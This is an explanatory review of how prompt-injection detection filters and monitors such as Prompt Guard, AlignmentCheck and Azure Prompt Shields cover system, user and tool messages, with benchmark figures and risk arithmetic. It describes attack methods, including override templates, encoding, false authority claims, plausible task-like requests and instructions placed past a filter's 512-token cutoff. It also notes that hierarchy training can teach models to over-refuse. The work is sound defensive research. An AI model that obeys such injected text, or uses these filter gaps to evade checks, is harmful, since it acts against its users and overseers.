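# How well separate detection filters stop prompt injection in system, user and tool messages

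## Message channels, detection filters and how success is measured

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker places an instruction in text that the model will read, and the attack succeeds if the model follows it against the wishes of the people who built or use the software. The programmer Simon Willison popularised the name in September 2022. It is based on SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs commands that someone has typed into a form.

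LLMs are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that a model has no formal way to tell the two apart. In a plain chatbot, the damage is usually a bad answer. Agents are LLMs connected to tools that read email, browse the web or move money. A hijacked agent can do more harm because it can act for the attacker with the user's permissions.

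One popular defence puts a second program, called a detection filter or detector, in front of the model. The filter scores incoming text and blocks or flags whatever looks like an attack. Much of its appeal is that it works with any existing model and needs no retraining. How well it protects the model depends on the kind of attack and on where in the conversation the text arrives.

### One conversation and its authors

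A chat model receives its input in labelled slots called message channels. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, illustrates them with an email assistant. The system message comes first and tells the model that it is an email assistant with three functions it can call, for reading, sending and forwarding an email. The user message is a request to read the latest email. The model responds with a tool call that names the read function and the newest email. The software runs the call and adds the email's text to the conversation as a tool result. The email proposes a meeting at ten, then instructs the assistant to forward the entire inbox to an outside address, which an unprotected model starts to do.

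The application's developer writes the system message, and the end user writes the user message. Some providers also have a separate developer message, which serves the same purpose as the system message. Almost anyone can put text into a tool result, for example by sending an email, posting a product review or buying advertising space on a web page that the tool reads. Wallace and colleagues trained models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank tool results.

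But a channel's label records how text entered the conversation, not who wrote it. If a developer's summariser pastes a web page under the words "summarise the following text" and sends everything as a user message, that message contains a third party's words. Wallace and colleagues advised such developers to move the task into the system message and leave the third-party text by itself in the user message. Anthropic is stricter. In *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, its current guidance for applications built on its Claude models, it tells developers to deliver third-party content only inside tool results, never in system messages or plain user text.

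Attackers have far fewer opportunities to insert text into the system message than into an inbox, but they can still do it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, consider developers who buy their system prompts from freelance prompt writers or run them through a third-party tool. A dishonest supplier can hide an instruction in the prompt that takes effect only when a certain trigger appears.

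### Jailbreaks, direct injections and indirect injections

A jailbreak is input, usually written by the user, that is meant to make a model break its own safety rules. In a typical case, a user claims that the safety mode is off and then asks for a phishing email. A direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it targets the system message. For example, a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to sell a car for one dollar. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the instruction sits in content that the model reads for them, such as the email in the example above.

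*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by what the attack has to overcome. A jailbreak gets past the model's safety training, and can do so without touching any application's instructions. An injection overrides the application's instructions, and can do so without asking for anything that safety training would refuse. For example, forwarding an email is an ordinary task for an email assistant, but the request is an attack if it comes from a stranger. This makes detection difficult for a filter that receives only the text, because the same sentence can be a legitimate request in the user message and an attack in a tool result.

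Researchers and companies classify jailbreaks and prompt injections differently. Anthropic groups jailbreaks with direct injections because the user is the adversary in both, and treats indirect injection as a separate threat in which the user is trustworthy. Jacob and colleagues count ordinary chatbot conversation as free of injections, reasoning that people do not attack themselves and that a bare chatbot has no application prompt to subvert. Under their definition, a filter that flags a jailbreak typed into a chatbot has raised a false alarm, while a jailbreak researcher would count the same flag as a correct detection. Two papers can therefore report different error rates for the same filter without either having made a mistake.

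### The main types of attack

The best-known type is the open override, which tells the model outright to drop its earlier instructions and do something else. Much of the research builds overrides from templates, and Zhang and colleagues list five. The simplest appends the attacker's instruction alone. Three others put something before it, either special characters such as line breaks, a dismissal of everything that came before, or a fake notice that the original task is complete. The fifth combines all of these. Forceful wording made a large difference to older models. In *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), adding an override to plain injected instructions raised the success rate against a GPT-4 agent from 24% to 47%.

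In persona or role-play attacks, which are mostly used for jailbreaking, the attacker asks the model to play a character who is not bound by the rules. Attackers can also encode an instruction so that a filter may not recognise it but a capable model can still decode it. They might use Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, or draw the words out of keyboard characters.

False claims of authority present an instruction as coming from someone entitled to give it, such as the user, the developer or the model's provider. AgentDojo's standard attack, for example, poses as an important message from the user. Debenedetti and colleagues tested whether the names used in the message matter. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases when it named nobody and 47.7% when it named both the user and the model correctly. Getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%,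 so guessing is risky for an attacker who knows little about the victim.

The last type is the plausible task-like request, which contains no override language and reads like the next step of the job. These requests are hard to filter because real web pages and emails are full of legitimate instructions. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page with an instruction to log in first, which an agent must follow to finish the purchase. However, plausible requests are not necessarily the most effective against the model. Debenedetti and colleagues compared a bare to-do note with their important-message wording, and the important message did better. Letting a hypothetical attacker choose the best of four wordings for each case raised the success rate by another 10%. This is a mild version of an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the defence.

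### Where a filter sits and what it returns

A filter can screen the user's message before the model sees it, each tool result before it enters the conversation, or both. Jacob and colleagues distinguish two operators. An application developer can run the filter on the application's own traffic, where it only has to handle one kind of text. A model provider can run it in front of the model for every customer, which is harder because the filter must avoid flagging a large volume of ordinary chat. *StepGuard* (2026) instead places its guard just before a tool runs, to check the action the model is about to take.

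Most filters are small classifiers that return a score, typically a probability between 0 and 1 that the text is an attack. The operator treats any text that scores above a chosen threshold as an attack. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) sets the threshold in a common way, at the score that 99% of a collection of harmless texts stay below, so the filter flags about 1% of harmless texts of that kind. The paper then applies the same threshold to other kinds of text, much as a company would after installing the filter, and the share of harmless texts flagged may no longer be about 1%. It also cuts every input to 512 tokens (word fragments), so the filter never scores anything past that point.

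The main alternative to a small classifier is an LLM judge, a general language model that the developer prompts to decide whether a text is an attack. Anthropic recommends asking a small Claude model whether each raw tool output contains an injection, with only true or false as the answer. The developer then doesn't have to choose a threshold, but also can't make the filter stricter or laxer by changing one number.

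What happens to flagged text varies more than one might expect:

- In PromptShield's design the application blocks the whole query and the user gets a refusal.
- AgentDojo's built-in filter reads each tool output and aborts the agent at the first alarm.
- In the filters that Li and colleagues tested, the software throws away the entire tool output and lets the agent carry on without it.
- Anthropic suggests replacing the output with an error or a stripped summary, and perhaps telling the user.
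- PromptArmor, an LLM-based defence that Li and colleagues describe, tries to cut out only the injected instruction and keep the rest.

How a filter handles a flagged message matters even when the detection is correct. An email containing an injected instruction may also contain the meeting time the user asked for, so discarding the whole email stops the attack but probably also prevents the assistant from completing the task.

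### Four rates

Two of the standard measures describe the filter alone, and two describe the whole system.

- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the filter flags. Some papers call it recall. One minus the TPR is the miss rate.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that the filter flags.
- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts in which the model does what the injected instruction asks.
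- Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completes when nobody attacks it.

Lowering the threshold raises both the TPR and the FPR, so neither figure means much without the other, and researchers often report the TPR at 1% FPR. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which describes Meta's open-source guardrail system, also compares filters at an equal loss of utility. For each filter, it picks the threshold that reduces the agent's utility on AgentDojo by 3%, then compares how many attacks still succeed. Lost utility is arguably closer to what an operator cares about than the share of flagged texts. AgentDojo also measures utility under attack, which is the share of attack cases in which the agent finishes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.

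An ASR depends on which cases are counted in its denominator. Weak agents often produce garbled output that neither obeys nor resists the injected instruction, so Zhan and colleagues report one ASR over all outputs and another over valid outputs only. A low ASR can also reflect the model's incompetence. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, presumably because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) has the cleanest procedure for evaluating a filter. It runs the filter first, launches attacks only with the texts that pass, and divides the successes by the total number of texts before filtering. Dividing by the number that passed would measure only how obedient the model is.

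### What gets through and works

That procedure measures residual success, the share of attacks that beat both the filter and the model. When attacks come in several types, it breaks down like this:

R = Σᵢ wᵢ × mᵢ × sᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of attacks of type i, mᵢ is the filter's miss rate on that type, and sᵢ is the chance that the model obeys an attack of that type once it has passed the filter. The sum runs over all types.

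Multiplying a filter's average miss rate from one paper by a model's average ASR from another gives the wrong result whenever the two vary together across attacks. In an invented example, half the attacks are open overrides and half are plausible task-like requests. The filter misses 5% of the overrides and 75% of the plausible requests. The model obeys 5% of the overrides that reach it and 45% of the plausible requests. The average miss rate is 40% and the average obedience rate is 25%, so multiplying the averages gives 10%. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 plus 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.45, which is 17%. The seven-point gap is the covariance between missing and obeying, which is positive here because the filter misses more of the type of attack that the model obeys more often.

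The error can also go in the other direction. If the filter mostly misses encoded texts that the model cannot decode, few of those misses lead to successful attacks. With the same four percentages, but with the model obeying 45% of the overrides and 5% of the encoded texts, residual success is only 3%.

There is some reason to expect filters and models to miss the same attacks. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of filters from several vendors, found that specialised jailbreak filters react more to the look of an attack than to harmful intent. Detection also varied widely by attack type, and the median specialised filter caught only 43.1% of attacks that used text drawn in keyboard characters. Li and colleagues suspect that many newer models were trained on widely used attack templates. If both are right, filters and models are strong against the same familiar wordings and weaker against unfamiliar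 ones, so the second barrier adds less protection than its average performance suggests.

The shares wᵢ can also change, because they describe a test set and a real attacker chooses the mix. In the invented case, an attacker who notices that overrides fail will send only plausible requests. Residual success then doubles from 17% to 34%, although neither the filter nor the model has changed.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

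Attacks are much rarer in an ordinary inbox than in a benchmark. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 tool results, 10 of which contain an injection, through a filter with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 1%. The filter catches 7 of the injections, and the other 3 reach the model. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless results, or about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in fifteen is real.

These assumptions are not pessimistic, since *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a security evaluation from Meta, reported that the company's first Prompt Guard filter caught 71.4% of indirect injections at a 1% FPR. If 1,000 of the same 10,000 results held injections, the same filter would catch 700 and raise 90 false alarms. It would look excellent only because the base rate of attacks was higher.

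A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more injections. At an FPR of 0.1%, the example would produce 10 false alarms instead of 100, which is why Jacob and colleagues test at that rate. At that rate, Prompt Guard caught 9.4% of the injections in their benchmark, while the filter they trained caught 65.3%.

False alarms are a bigger problem for agents, because one task involves several tool calls and a single false alarm can end it. If a filter flags harmless results at a rate f, and alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n results is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Li and colleagues count an average of 3.49 steps per task in AgentDojo and 7.10 in their own benchmark. If each step returns one tool result, an FPR of 1% per result gives a false alarm in about 3.4% of average-length tasks in AgentDojo and 6.9% in Li and colleagues' benchmark. For AgentDojo's longest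 tasks, which need 18 calls, the figure is about 17%.

In practice, false alarms are only roughly independent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran filters over harmless AgentDojo outputs. One filter flagged 30.1% of outputs and would have stopped 69.1% of tasks, close to the 71% that the formula predicts for a task of average length. Another flagged 29.5% of outputs but would have stopped only 59.8% of tasks, presumably because its false alarms were concentrated in fewer tasks. Operators therefore need the per-task figure, since the per-message figure can make an unusable filter look usable.

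### The benchmarks

Two of the benchmarks are collections of text. The German company deepset published prompt-injections, a set of short prompts, each labelled as an injection or as harmless. NotInject, introduced in *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), consists of 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". It measures over-defence, the blocking of harmless text because it resembles an attack. Li and Liu found the words by comparing their frequency in attack and non-attack datasets, had a language model write harmless sentences containing them, and checked the results by hand.

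*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIPIA, a benchmark that plants instructions at the beginning, middle or end of emails, news articles, tables and answers about code, then gives the model a question to answer or a text to summarise. The test set has 86,250 prompts. Yi and colleagues score the model's reply partly by rules and partly with an LLM judge. The model has no tools and receives the planted text inside the prompt, so BIPIA tests indirect injection without a real tool channel.

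InjecAgent uses tool results, but only one per case. Zhan and colleagues combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each case assumes that the agent has already made the right tool call and received a poisoned result, and the score depends on which tool it calls next. An attack that steals data counts as a success only if the agent both fetches the data and sends it off.

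AgentDojo tests agents on whole tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments. Its first version has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. A program checks the final state of the environment, for instance whether the money moved, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool an LLM judge. Li and colleagues built AgentDyn on the same pattern after noticing that only 6 of those 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. AgentDyn has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and every task includes at least one legitimate third-party instruction that the agent must follow.

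τ-bench (or tau-bench) is not a security benchmark. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had agents serve simulated customers in 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and scored the final state of the database along with the information given to the customer. Its use for filters is as a supply of realistic, harmless tool results. It has since gained a telecom domain, and according to *J-tau* (2026), which adapts it to Japanese, it still contains some tasks that nobody can solve.

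Agent Security Bench is the broadest of the eight, with ten scenarios and 400 tasks. Zhang and colleagues attack through the user message, the tool result, the system message and the agent's stored memory, and count an attack as successful when the agent uses the attacker's tools.

| Benchmark | Authors | Channel tested | Unit scored | Detection or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset prompt-injections | deepset | User-style prompts | One labelled text | Detection |
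| NotInject | Li and Liu | User-style sentences, all harmless | One text | Detection (false alarms only) |
| BIPIA | Yi and colleagues | Third-party content inside the prompt | One model reply | Model's behaviour, no tools |
| InjecAgent | Zhan and colleagues | Tool result | The agent's next one or two tool calls | Agent's behaviour |
| AgentDojo | Debenedetti and colleagues | Tool result | State of the environment after a full task | Agent's behaviour |
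| AgentDyn | Li and colleagues | Tool result | State of the environment after a full task | Agent's behaviour |
| τ-bench | Yao and colleagues | None (no attacks) | Final database and answers to the customer | Agent's behaviour on ordinary tasks |
| Agent Security Bench | Zhang and colleagues | User message, tool result, system message, memory | Whether the agent uses the attacker's tools | Agent's behaviour |

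The last column describes what each benchmark's makers intended, but other researchers often use the material differently. *Passing the Test You Trained On* takes tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, which were built to test behaviour, and uses them to test whether filters detect attacks, with no agent running. Versions of the same benchmark can also differ. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo as having over 900 pairings of user task and attack, while the original had 629, so two AgentDojo figures from different years may not cover the same cases.

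## Which channels today's filters are built to read

A detection filter can only stop text that the surrounding software passes to it. Providers document which messages their filters are meant to check, but in most products the developer decides which ones the filter reads. Meta's Prompt Guard is a good main case because Meta has published a lot about it and changed its view between versions of what a filter should look for in third-party text.

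### Prompt Guard 1 and its two attack labels

Meta released the first Prompt Guard in 2024 alongside its Llama 3.1 models. It is a fine-tuned copy of mDeBERTa-v3-base, a small multilingual Microsoft model that labels text instead of writing replies. Meta's documentation page for this version, *Prompt-Guard-86M*, lists 86 million parameters in the main network and another 192 million in the table that turns words into numbers. The classifier is small enough to run before every LLM call without special hardware. Its training data combined harmless web text, ordinary prompts, known attacks and synthetic injections that Meta wrote.

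The classifier gives each text three probabilities that add up to one, for the labels benign, injection and jailbreak. The jailbreak label covers explicit attempts to override the system prompt or the model's training. The injection label is much broader and includes any command that seems out of place. Meta's example is a web page containing an instruction to recommend one product over all others. Both labels depend on the wording, not on who wrote it, so an email with a command for the model to ignore its instructions gets the jailbreak label even though it is an indirect prompt injection.

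Meta advised developers to judge user messages by the jailbreak probability alone, because users need some freedom in how they address an application. For third-party text, such as search results and tool outputs, it advised adding the jailbreak and injection probabilities, because such text carries the most risk and shouldn't contain anything that looks like a prompt. In the sample code, a tool result reporting a successful login scores 0.02 on the combined measure, while one that tells the model to send the user to a website for a password reset scores 0.97.

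The classifier has no information about the channel, so the developer has to account for it by choosing the right score. The combined score also doesn't separate bad instructions from good ones, since a comment in Meta's sample code describes it as the probability of any embedded instructions, "malicious or benign". If a checkout page has an instruction to log in first, as in AgentDyn, flagging the page fits Meta's definition even though it is a false alarm for a user trying to buy something.

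Meta's own figures for version 1 vary a lot with the test set. On texts from the same datasets as the training data, it caught 99.9% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 0.4%, and 99.5% of injections at 0.8%. On jailbreaks from a dataset that Meta kept out of training, it caught 97.5%, but the FPR rose to 3.9%. On machine translations of those jailbreaks into other languages, it caught 91.5% at an FPR of 5.3%. Its lowest detection rate was on indirect injections, the test closest to an agent's tool results. It caught 71.4% of them, the same figure that *CYBERSECEVAL 3* reported.

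### What version 2 dropped and what it gained

In April 2025 Meta released version 2, which removed the injection label and classifies text only as benign or malicious. Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* defines malicious text as text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. Meta says the old injection objective proved "too broad to be useful". *LlamaFirewall* adds that version 1 raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. This seems right, because a classifier that reads only the checkout page can't determine whether the user asked to buy anything.

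The drawback is that plausible task-like requests now fall outside the definition. The line about recommending a product contains no override, so version 2 should label it benign. Yet Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a documentation page current in August 2026, recommends that developers move to version 2 and says it can replace version 1 in all use cases. That may be true of the software, but a developer who used the injection label to screen tool results loses that check and needs another.

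Version 2 also has a new training objective. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that shrinks as the model gives more probability to the correct label. It never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model towards greater certainty about texts that it already labels correctly. Meta added a second penalty based on energy, a quantity that comes from the classifier's raw scores before they become probabilities. In the standard definition, if the raw scores are a for benign and b for malicious, the energy is

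E = −log(eᵃ + eᵇ)

Suppose a harmless text gets raw scores of 10 and 0. Its energy is about −10, and its probability of being benign is 99.995%. With raw scores of 3 and 0, the energy is about −3 and the probability is 95%. Both pairs of scores classify the text correctly, but Meta's added penalty discourages the first because it applies to large negative energies on harmless texts. The penalty is meant to keep the classifier from overfitting to the harmless texts in its training data, which would make it unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

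Meta credits the new objective with a large improvement on its own private benchmark of jailbreaks. At a 1% FPR on English text, version 1 caught 21.2% of attacks and version 2 caught 97.5%. Yet version 1 had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.987 on the same benchmark, meaning that a randomly chosen attack had a 98.7% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. The two results are compatible if a few per cent of harmless texts scored as high as most of the attacks. An operator who accepts only 1% false alarms must then set the threshold so high that most attacks get through. AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use, so it is a poor guide to how well a filter works at a low FPR.

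Meta gives two AUCs for version 2, 0.998 on the model page and 0.98 in *LlamaFirewall*, perhaps because someone dropped a digit. The benchmark covers the explicit jailbreak techniques that version 2 targets but leaves out hidden requests with no override language.

Version 2 comes in two sizes. The larger has the same 86-million-parameter base as before. The smaller has 22 million parameters and takes 19.3 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens on a data-centre graphics chip, compared with 92.4 milliseconds for the larger. By Meta's figures, the smaller model caught 88.7% of English attacks at a 1% FPR. It is weaker in other languages, with an AUC of 0.942 against 0.995, because its base model has no multilingual edition. For both sizes, Meta changed how the classifier splits text into tokens, so that attackers can't disguise an override as easily by inserting spaces or breaking up words.

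### How LlamaFirewall assigns scanners to roles

LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses in production, packages Prompt Guard 2 with several other scanners. It sorts messages into five roles: system, user, tool, assistant and memory. The assistant role covers what the model writes, including its tool calls. The developer lists which scanners run on each role, and LlamaFirewall does not scan messages whose role is not listed.

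Meta's own materials contain three different assignments for Prompt Guard:

- The first example in Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall* runs it on user messages only.
- Meta's *Prompt Guard Scanner Tutorial* runs it on user and system messages. Every text in the demonstration is a user message, though, so the system scanner has nothing to read.
- For its tests on AgentDojo, *LlamaFirewall* ran it on user messages and tool results, on the grounds that these may contain injected text.

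The first two are only examples, but a developer who copied either one into an email agent would leave every email unscanned. Both would also leave third-party web pages unscanned, although Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* describes Prompt Guard as a scanner for both user input and untrusted content such as web data.

The AgentDojo assignment leaves out the system message, which didn't affect the results because AgentDojo plants its attacks in tool results. But *LlamaFirewall* also lists system prompts among the places where real attackers hide instructions, so Meta's reason for skipping them doesn't apply to every application.

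### What the alignment check adds

For attacks without override language, Meta recommends a second scanner called AlignmentCheck, which it still describes as experimental. *LlamaFirewall* illustrates how the two scanners divide the work with the example of a travel-planning agent. The agent opens a review site containing hidden instructions to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an outside server. If Prompt Guard recognises the override, the software drops the page. If not, AlignmentCheck may still stop the agent when it turns from planning the trip to collecting the user's messages.

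AlignmentCheck is a general LLM with a fixed prompt and a few worked examples. After each step, it receives the user's original request, the agent's earlier steps and the latest action, and decides whether that action serves the request. It is instructed to give the agent the benefit of the doubt. In one recorded case, the user asked an agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The agent opened the first site and then one the user had never mentioned, and AlignmentCheck flagged the second visit.

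AlignmentCheck does not read tool results. Meta left them out because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the checker. This protection is incomplete, because the agent may repeat injected text in its reasoning, which AlignmentCheck does read. Without the tool results, AlignmentCheck can't detect an attack until the agent starts to act on it, so the software must hold each action until the check finishes. In the recorded case, the two checks took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds.

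Meta tested both scanners by replaying recorded AgentDojo conversations from ten models. If an attack had succeeded in the recording and a scanner flagged the conversation at any point, Meta counted it as prevented. If a scanner flagged a harmless conversation in which the agent had finished its task, Meta counted the task as lost. All the attacks used AgentDojo's important-message wording. These are Meta's own figures:

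| Scanners | ASR | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.63% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 7.53% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck (using Llama 4 Maverick) | 2.89% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Prompt Guard let through 43% of the attacks that had succeeded without it, and AlignmentCheck let through 16%. If their misses were independent, the pair would let through 7%, for an attack success rate of about 1.2%. The measured rate is higher, at 1.75%, because AlignmentCheck missed 23% of the attacks that got past Prompt Guard. The two scanners therefore share some weak points, even though they read different messages. AlignmentCheck also stopped about one in ten of the tasks that the agents had completed without it, while Prompt Guard stopped about one in seventy.

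At a different threshold, which reduces utility by 3%, Meta reports that Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of AgentDojo attacks. With the same utility loss, version 1 prevented 67.6%, and the best competing filter in the comparison, made by Protect AI, prevented 22.2%. The gap between Meta's two versions is much smaller here than on the private jailbreak benchmark, so the jump from 21.2% to 97.5% on that benchmark is a poor predictor of how much an agent would gain from upgrading.

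AlignmentCheck's performance also depends heavily on the LLM that runs it. On 600 agent scenarios that Meta wrote, half of them attacks, Llama 4 Maverick detected over 83% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 2.5%. The smallest Llama models raised so many false alarms that Meta considers them impractical for this use.

### Filters from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft keeps the division between user text and third-party text that Meta abandoned. Its Prompt Shields, part of the Azure cloud service, consist of one shield for attacks by the user and one for attacks in documents. The user shield covers attempts to change the rules, fake conversation turns, role-play and encoding. The document shield covers the same four categories and six more defined by the attacker's goal, such as fraud, stealing data or spreading malware. Like Meta's advice for version 1, Microsoft's design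 applies a wider definition of an attack to third-party text.

Developers can call the shields directly or through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. The direct interface has one field for the user's prompt and another for a list of documents, but none for the system message. It returns a separate yes or no for the prompt and for each document. In Foundry, the user shield scans user input, while the document shield can scan user input and tool results. Microsoft says scanning tool results is a preview feature for agents only. Developers choose whether each shield blocks attacks or only records them, and where it runs among the points Microsoft offers for that shield.

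Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails also lets developers tag the parts of the input that the filter should check, so a missing or misplaced tag could leave an attack unscanned.

OpenAI's approach is closer to AlignmentCheck. Its *Prompt Injection Detection* documentation, from November 2025, describes an LLM judge that compares each proposed tool call with the user's goal before the call runs, then compares the tool's output with the same goal. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, the judge should block both an attempt to wire money and a weather report that includes the user's bank balance. Unlike AlignmentCheck, the judge reads tool results, but it looks for content unrelated to the request rather than for planted instructions, so an injection that stays on topic could pass.

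OpenAI tested judge models on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of them with a misaligned step. It reports that the default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, caught 98.6% of the bad cases at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). The smaller GPT-4.1 nano caught none at that rate despite an AUC of 0.943, a more extreme case of Prompt Guard 1's problem. The test cases were probably easier to catch than real attacks. In OpenAI's example of a bad case, the user wants to schedule a meeting and the agent also looks up bank accounts. The default judge takes about 1.5 seconds for a typical check, which would noticeably slow an agent that calls many tools.

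Anthropic recommends screening tool outputs with a small model, but developers have to build that screen themselves. For user messages, Anthropic suggests a similar screen that checks whether the content refers to harmful, illegal or explicit activities. It also suggests filtering user input for known injection patterns, because a screen for harmful topics would miss a polite request to ignore the system message. Anthropic runs one set of filters itself, which checks screenshots for injections when Claude operates a computer through Anthropic's computer use tool. When these classifiers find an injection, they steer Claude to ask the user before acting. Developers can opt out of them.

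The table gives the documented coverage by channel. "Optional" means that the developer has to switch the scan on, configure it or build it.

| Filter | System message | User message | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 in LlamaFirewall | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| AlignmentCheck in LlamaFirewall | Not scanned | Not scanned, but supplies the goal | Not scanned; the check reads the agent's actions |
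| Azure Prompt Shields | Not scanned | Optional | Optional; in Foundry, a preview feature for agents |
| OpenAI's Prompt Injection Detection | Not scanned | Not scanned, but supplies the goal | Optional, together with tool calls |
| Anthropic's guidance for Claude | Not scanned | Optional | Optional, except computer-use screenshots, which Anthropic scans by default |

### When a filter never receives the text

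If the software doesn't pass a channel's content to the filter, the filter misses every attack in that channel, whatever its benchmark score. Whether those attacks succeed then depends entirely on the model.

Suppose 20% of the attacks on an agent arrive in user messages and 80% in tool results, and the developer scans only user messages with a filter that has a TPR of 97.5%. The filter catches 97.5% of the 20%, or 19.5% of all attacks. Replacing it with a perfect filter would raise the total by half a percentage point, while also scanning the tool results with a filter that has a TPR of 50% would add 40 points. A developer should therefore find out where attacks on the application can arrive before comparing benchmark scores. Microsoft similarly tells customers whose shields miss attacks they expected to catch to check that the scanning points match where the attacks occur.

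A filter can also miss part of a channel that it does scan. Both versions of Prompt Guard read at most 512 tokens at a time, and Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. A web page of 5,000 tokens needs ten segments. If the developer's code cuts the page off at the limit instead, the filter reads only about a tenth of it, and an attacker can put the instruction past the cutoff. Scanning the whole page makes a false alarm more likely, because each segment can trigger one. With a false positive rate of 1% per segment and independent errors, a harmless page of that length has a 9.6% chance of triggering at least one.

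Developers have understandable reasons for not scanning the system message. They usually wrote it themselves, and it is full of firm instructions that a classifier might mistake for an override. If the text is fixed, they can review it once instead of scanning it on every request. These reasons no longer apply when the message contains text from someone else, such as a prompt bought from a freelancer or a document that the application pastes in. Of the products in the table, only LlamaFirewall has a documented setting for scanning such text in the system message, and the developer has to turn it on.

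## The same instruction in the system, user and tool channels

A filter can only prevent attacks that would have worked without it, so the attack success rate without a filter limits how much the filter can help. This rate varies by channel because developers train models to give different weight to system, user and tool text. If the model would have ignored an injected instruction, blocking the text prevents no attack and may stop the user's task from being finished.

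### How OpenAI trains the ranking

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the company's current ranking of messages, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and tool. A model should follow a lower-ranked message only where it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. In OpenAI's example, a developer message tells a maths tutor not to give away answers, and the user asks for just the answer. The model should instead start working through the problem with the user.

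OpenAI teaches the ranking by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for replies that follow the right message. But the model may fail a task because the instructions are complicated, even though it ranked them correctly. An LLM judge assigning rewards may also misjudge a reply. The model may also learn to refuse too much, since a refusal rarely breaks a rule. OpenAI's training set, IH-Challenge, avoids the first two problems by using very simple tasks. A higher-ranked message sets a rule, such as answering only yes or no, a lower-ranked message is written to make the model break it, and a short program checks the reply. OpenAI also designed the set so that no single shortcut, such as refusing everything, earns a high reward on every task.

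After this training, an internal version of GPT-5 Mini scored 0.95 on OpenAI's test of conflicts between system and user messages, up from 0.84. Its score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user messages but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer messages. OpenAI's announcement reports improvement on two benchmarks for instructions hidden in tool results but gives no figures. One of these benchmarks uses a fixed list of attacks, so a gain on it may not carry over to attackers who adapt. The model's replies also became slightly less appealing by OpenAI's own measures, with the win rate against the older o1 model falling from 0.71 to 0.66.

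### Conflicts with users and conflicts with tools

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) gives figures for both the user and tool channels. The three researchers, who work at the AI security company HiddenLayer, ran 32 model configurations five times each through two kinds of conflict. In the first, the system message sets a rule and the user asks for something that breaks it. In the second, the user makes an ordinary request, and a tool result the model reads while handling it contains a conflicting instruction.

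On average, models followed the system message in 84.6% of conflicts with users, but resisted the injected instruction in only 69.6% of conflicts with tool results. The attack success rate (ASR) was therefore about 15% in the user channel and 30% in the tool channel. A perfect filter could lower the ASR by about twice as many percentage points in the tool channel as in the user channel.

The two rates come from different instructions, so the channel may not explain the whole gap. Most of the requests are also harmless, because McCauley and colleagues wanted to test ranking separately from general safety training, so the 30% doesn't measure how often agents hand over private files. Resistance also varies with the request. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 37 models, models resisted 88% of injected purchases and 97% of attempts to close support tickets in bulk, but only about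 half of the instructions to add a disclaimer or change a small fact.

The averages also conceal very large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every tool injection, so on these tests a filter could only have caused false alarms. Qwen 3 235B resisted about 5%. A filter that caught nine in ten of the attacks on Qwen would have left an ASR of 9% to 10%, roughly what Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed with no filter at all. (This assumes that the attacks the filter missed were as likely to work as the rest.)

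A model that keeps to the system message when a user challenges it may still follow instructions injected through tool results. Grok 4.20 kept to the system message in 96% of cases where the user openly challenged it, but resisted only about 61% of tool injections. A developer who tested it only by typing attacks into the chat window would underestimate the need for a filter on tool results.

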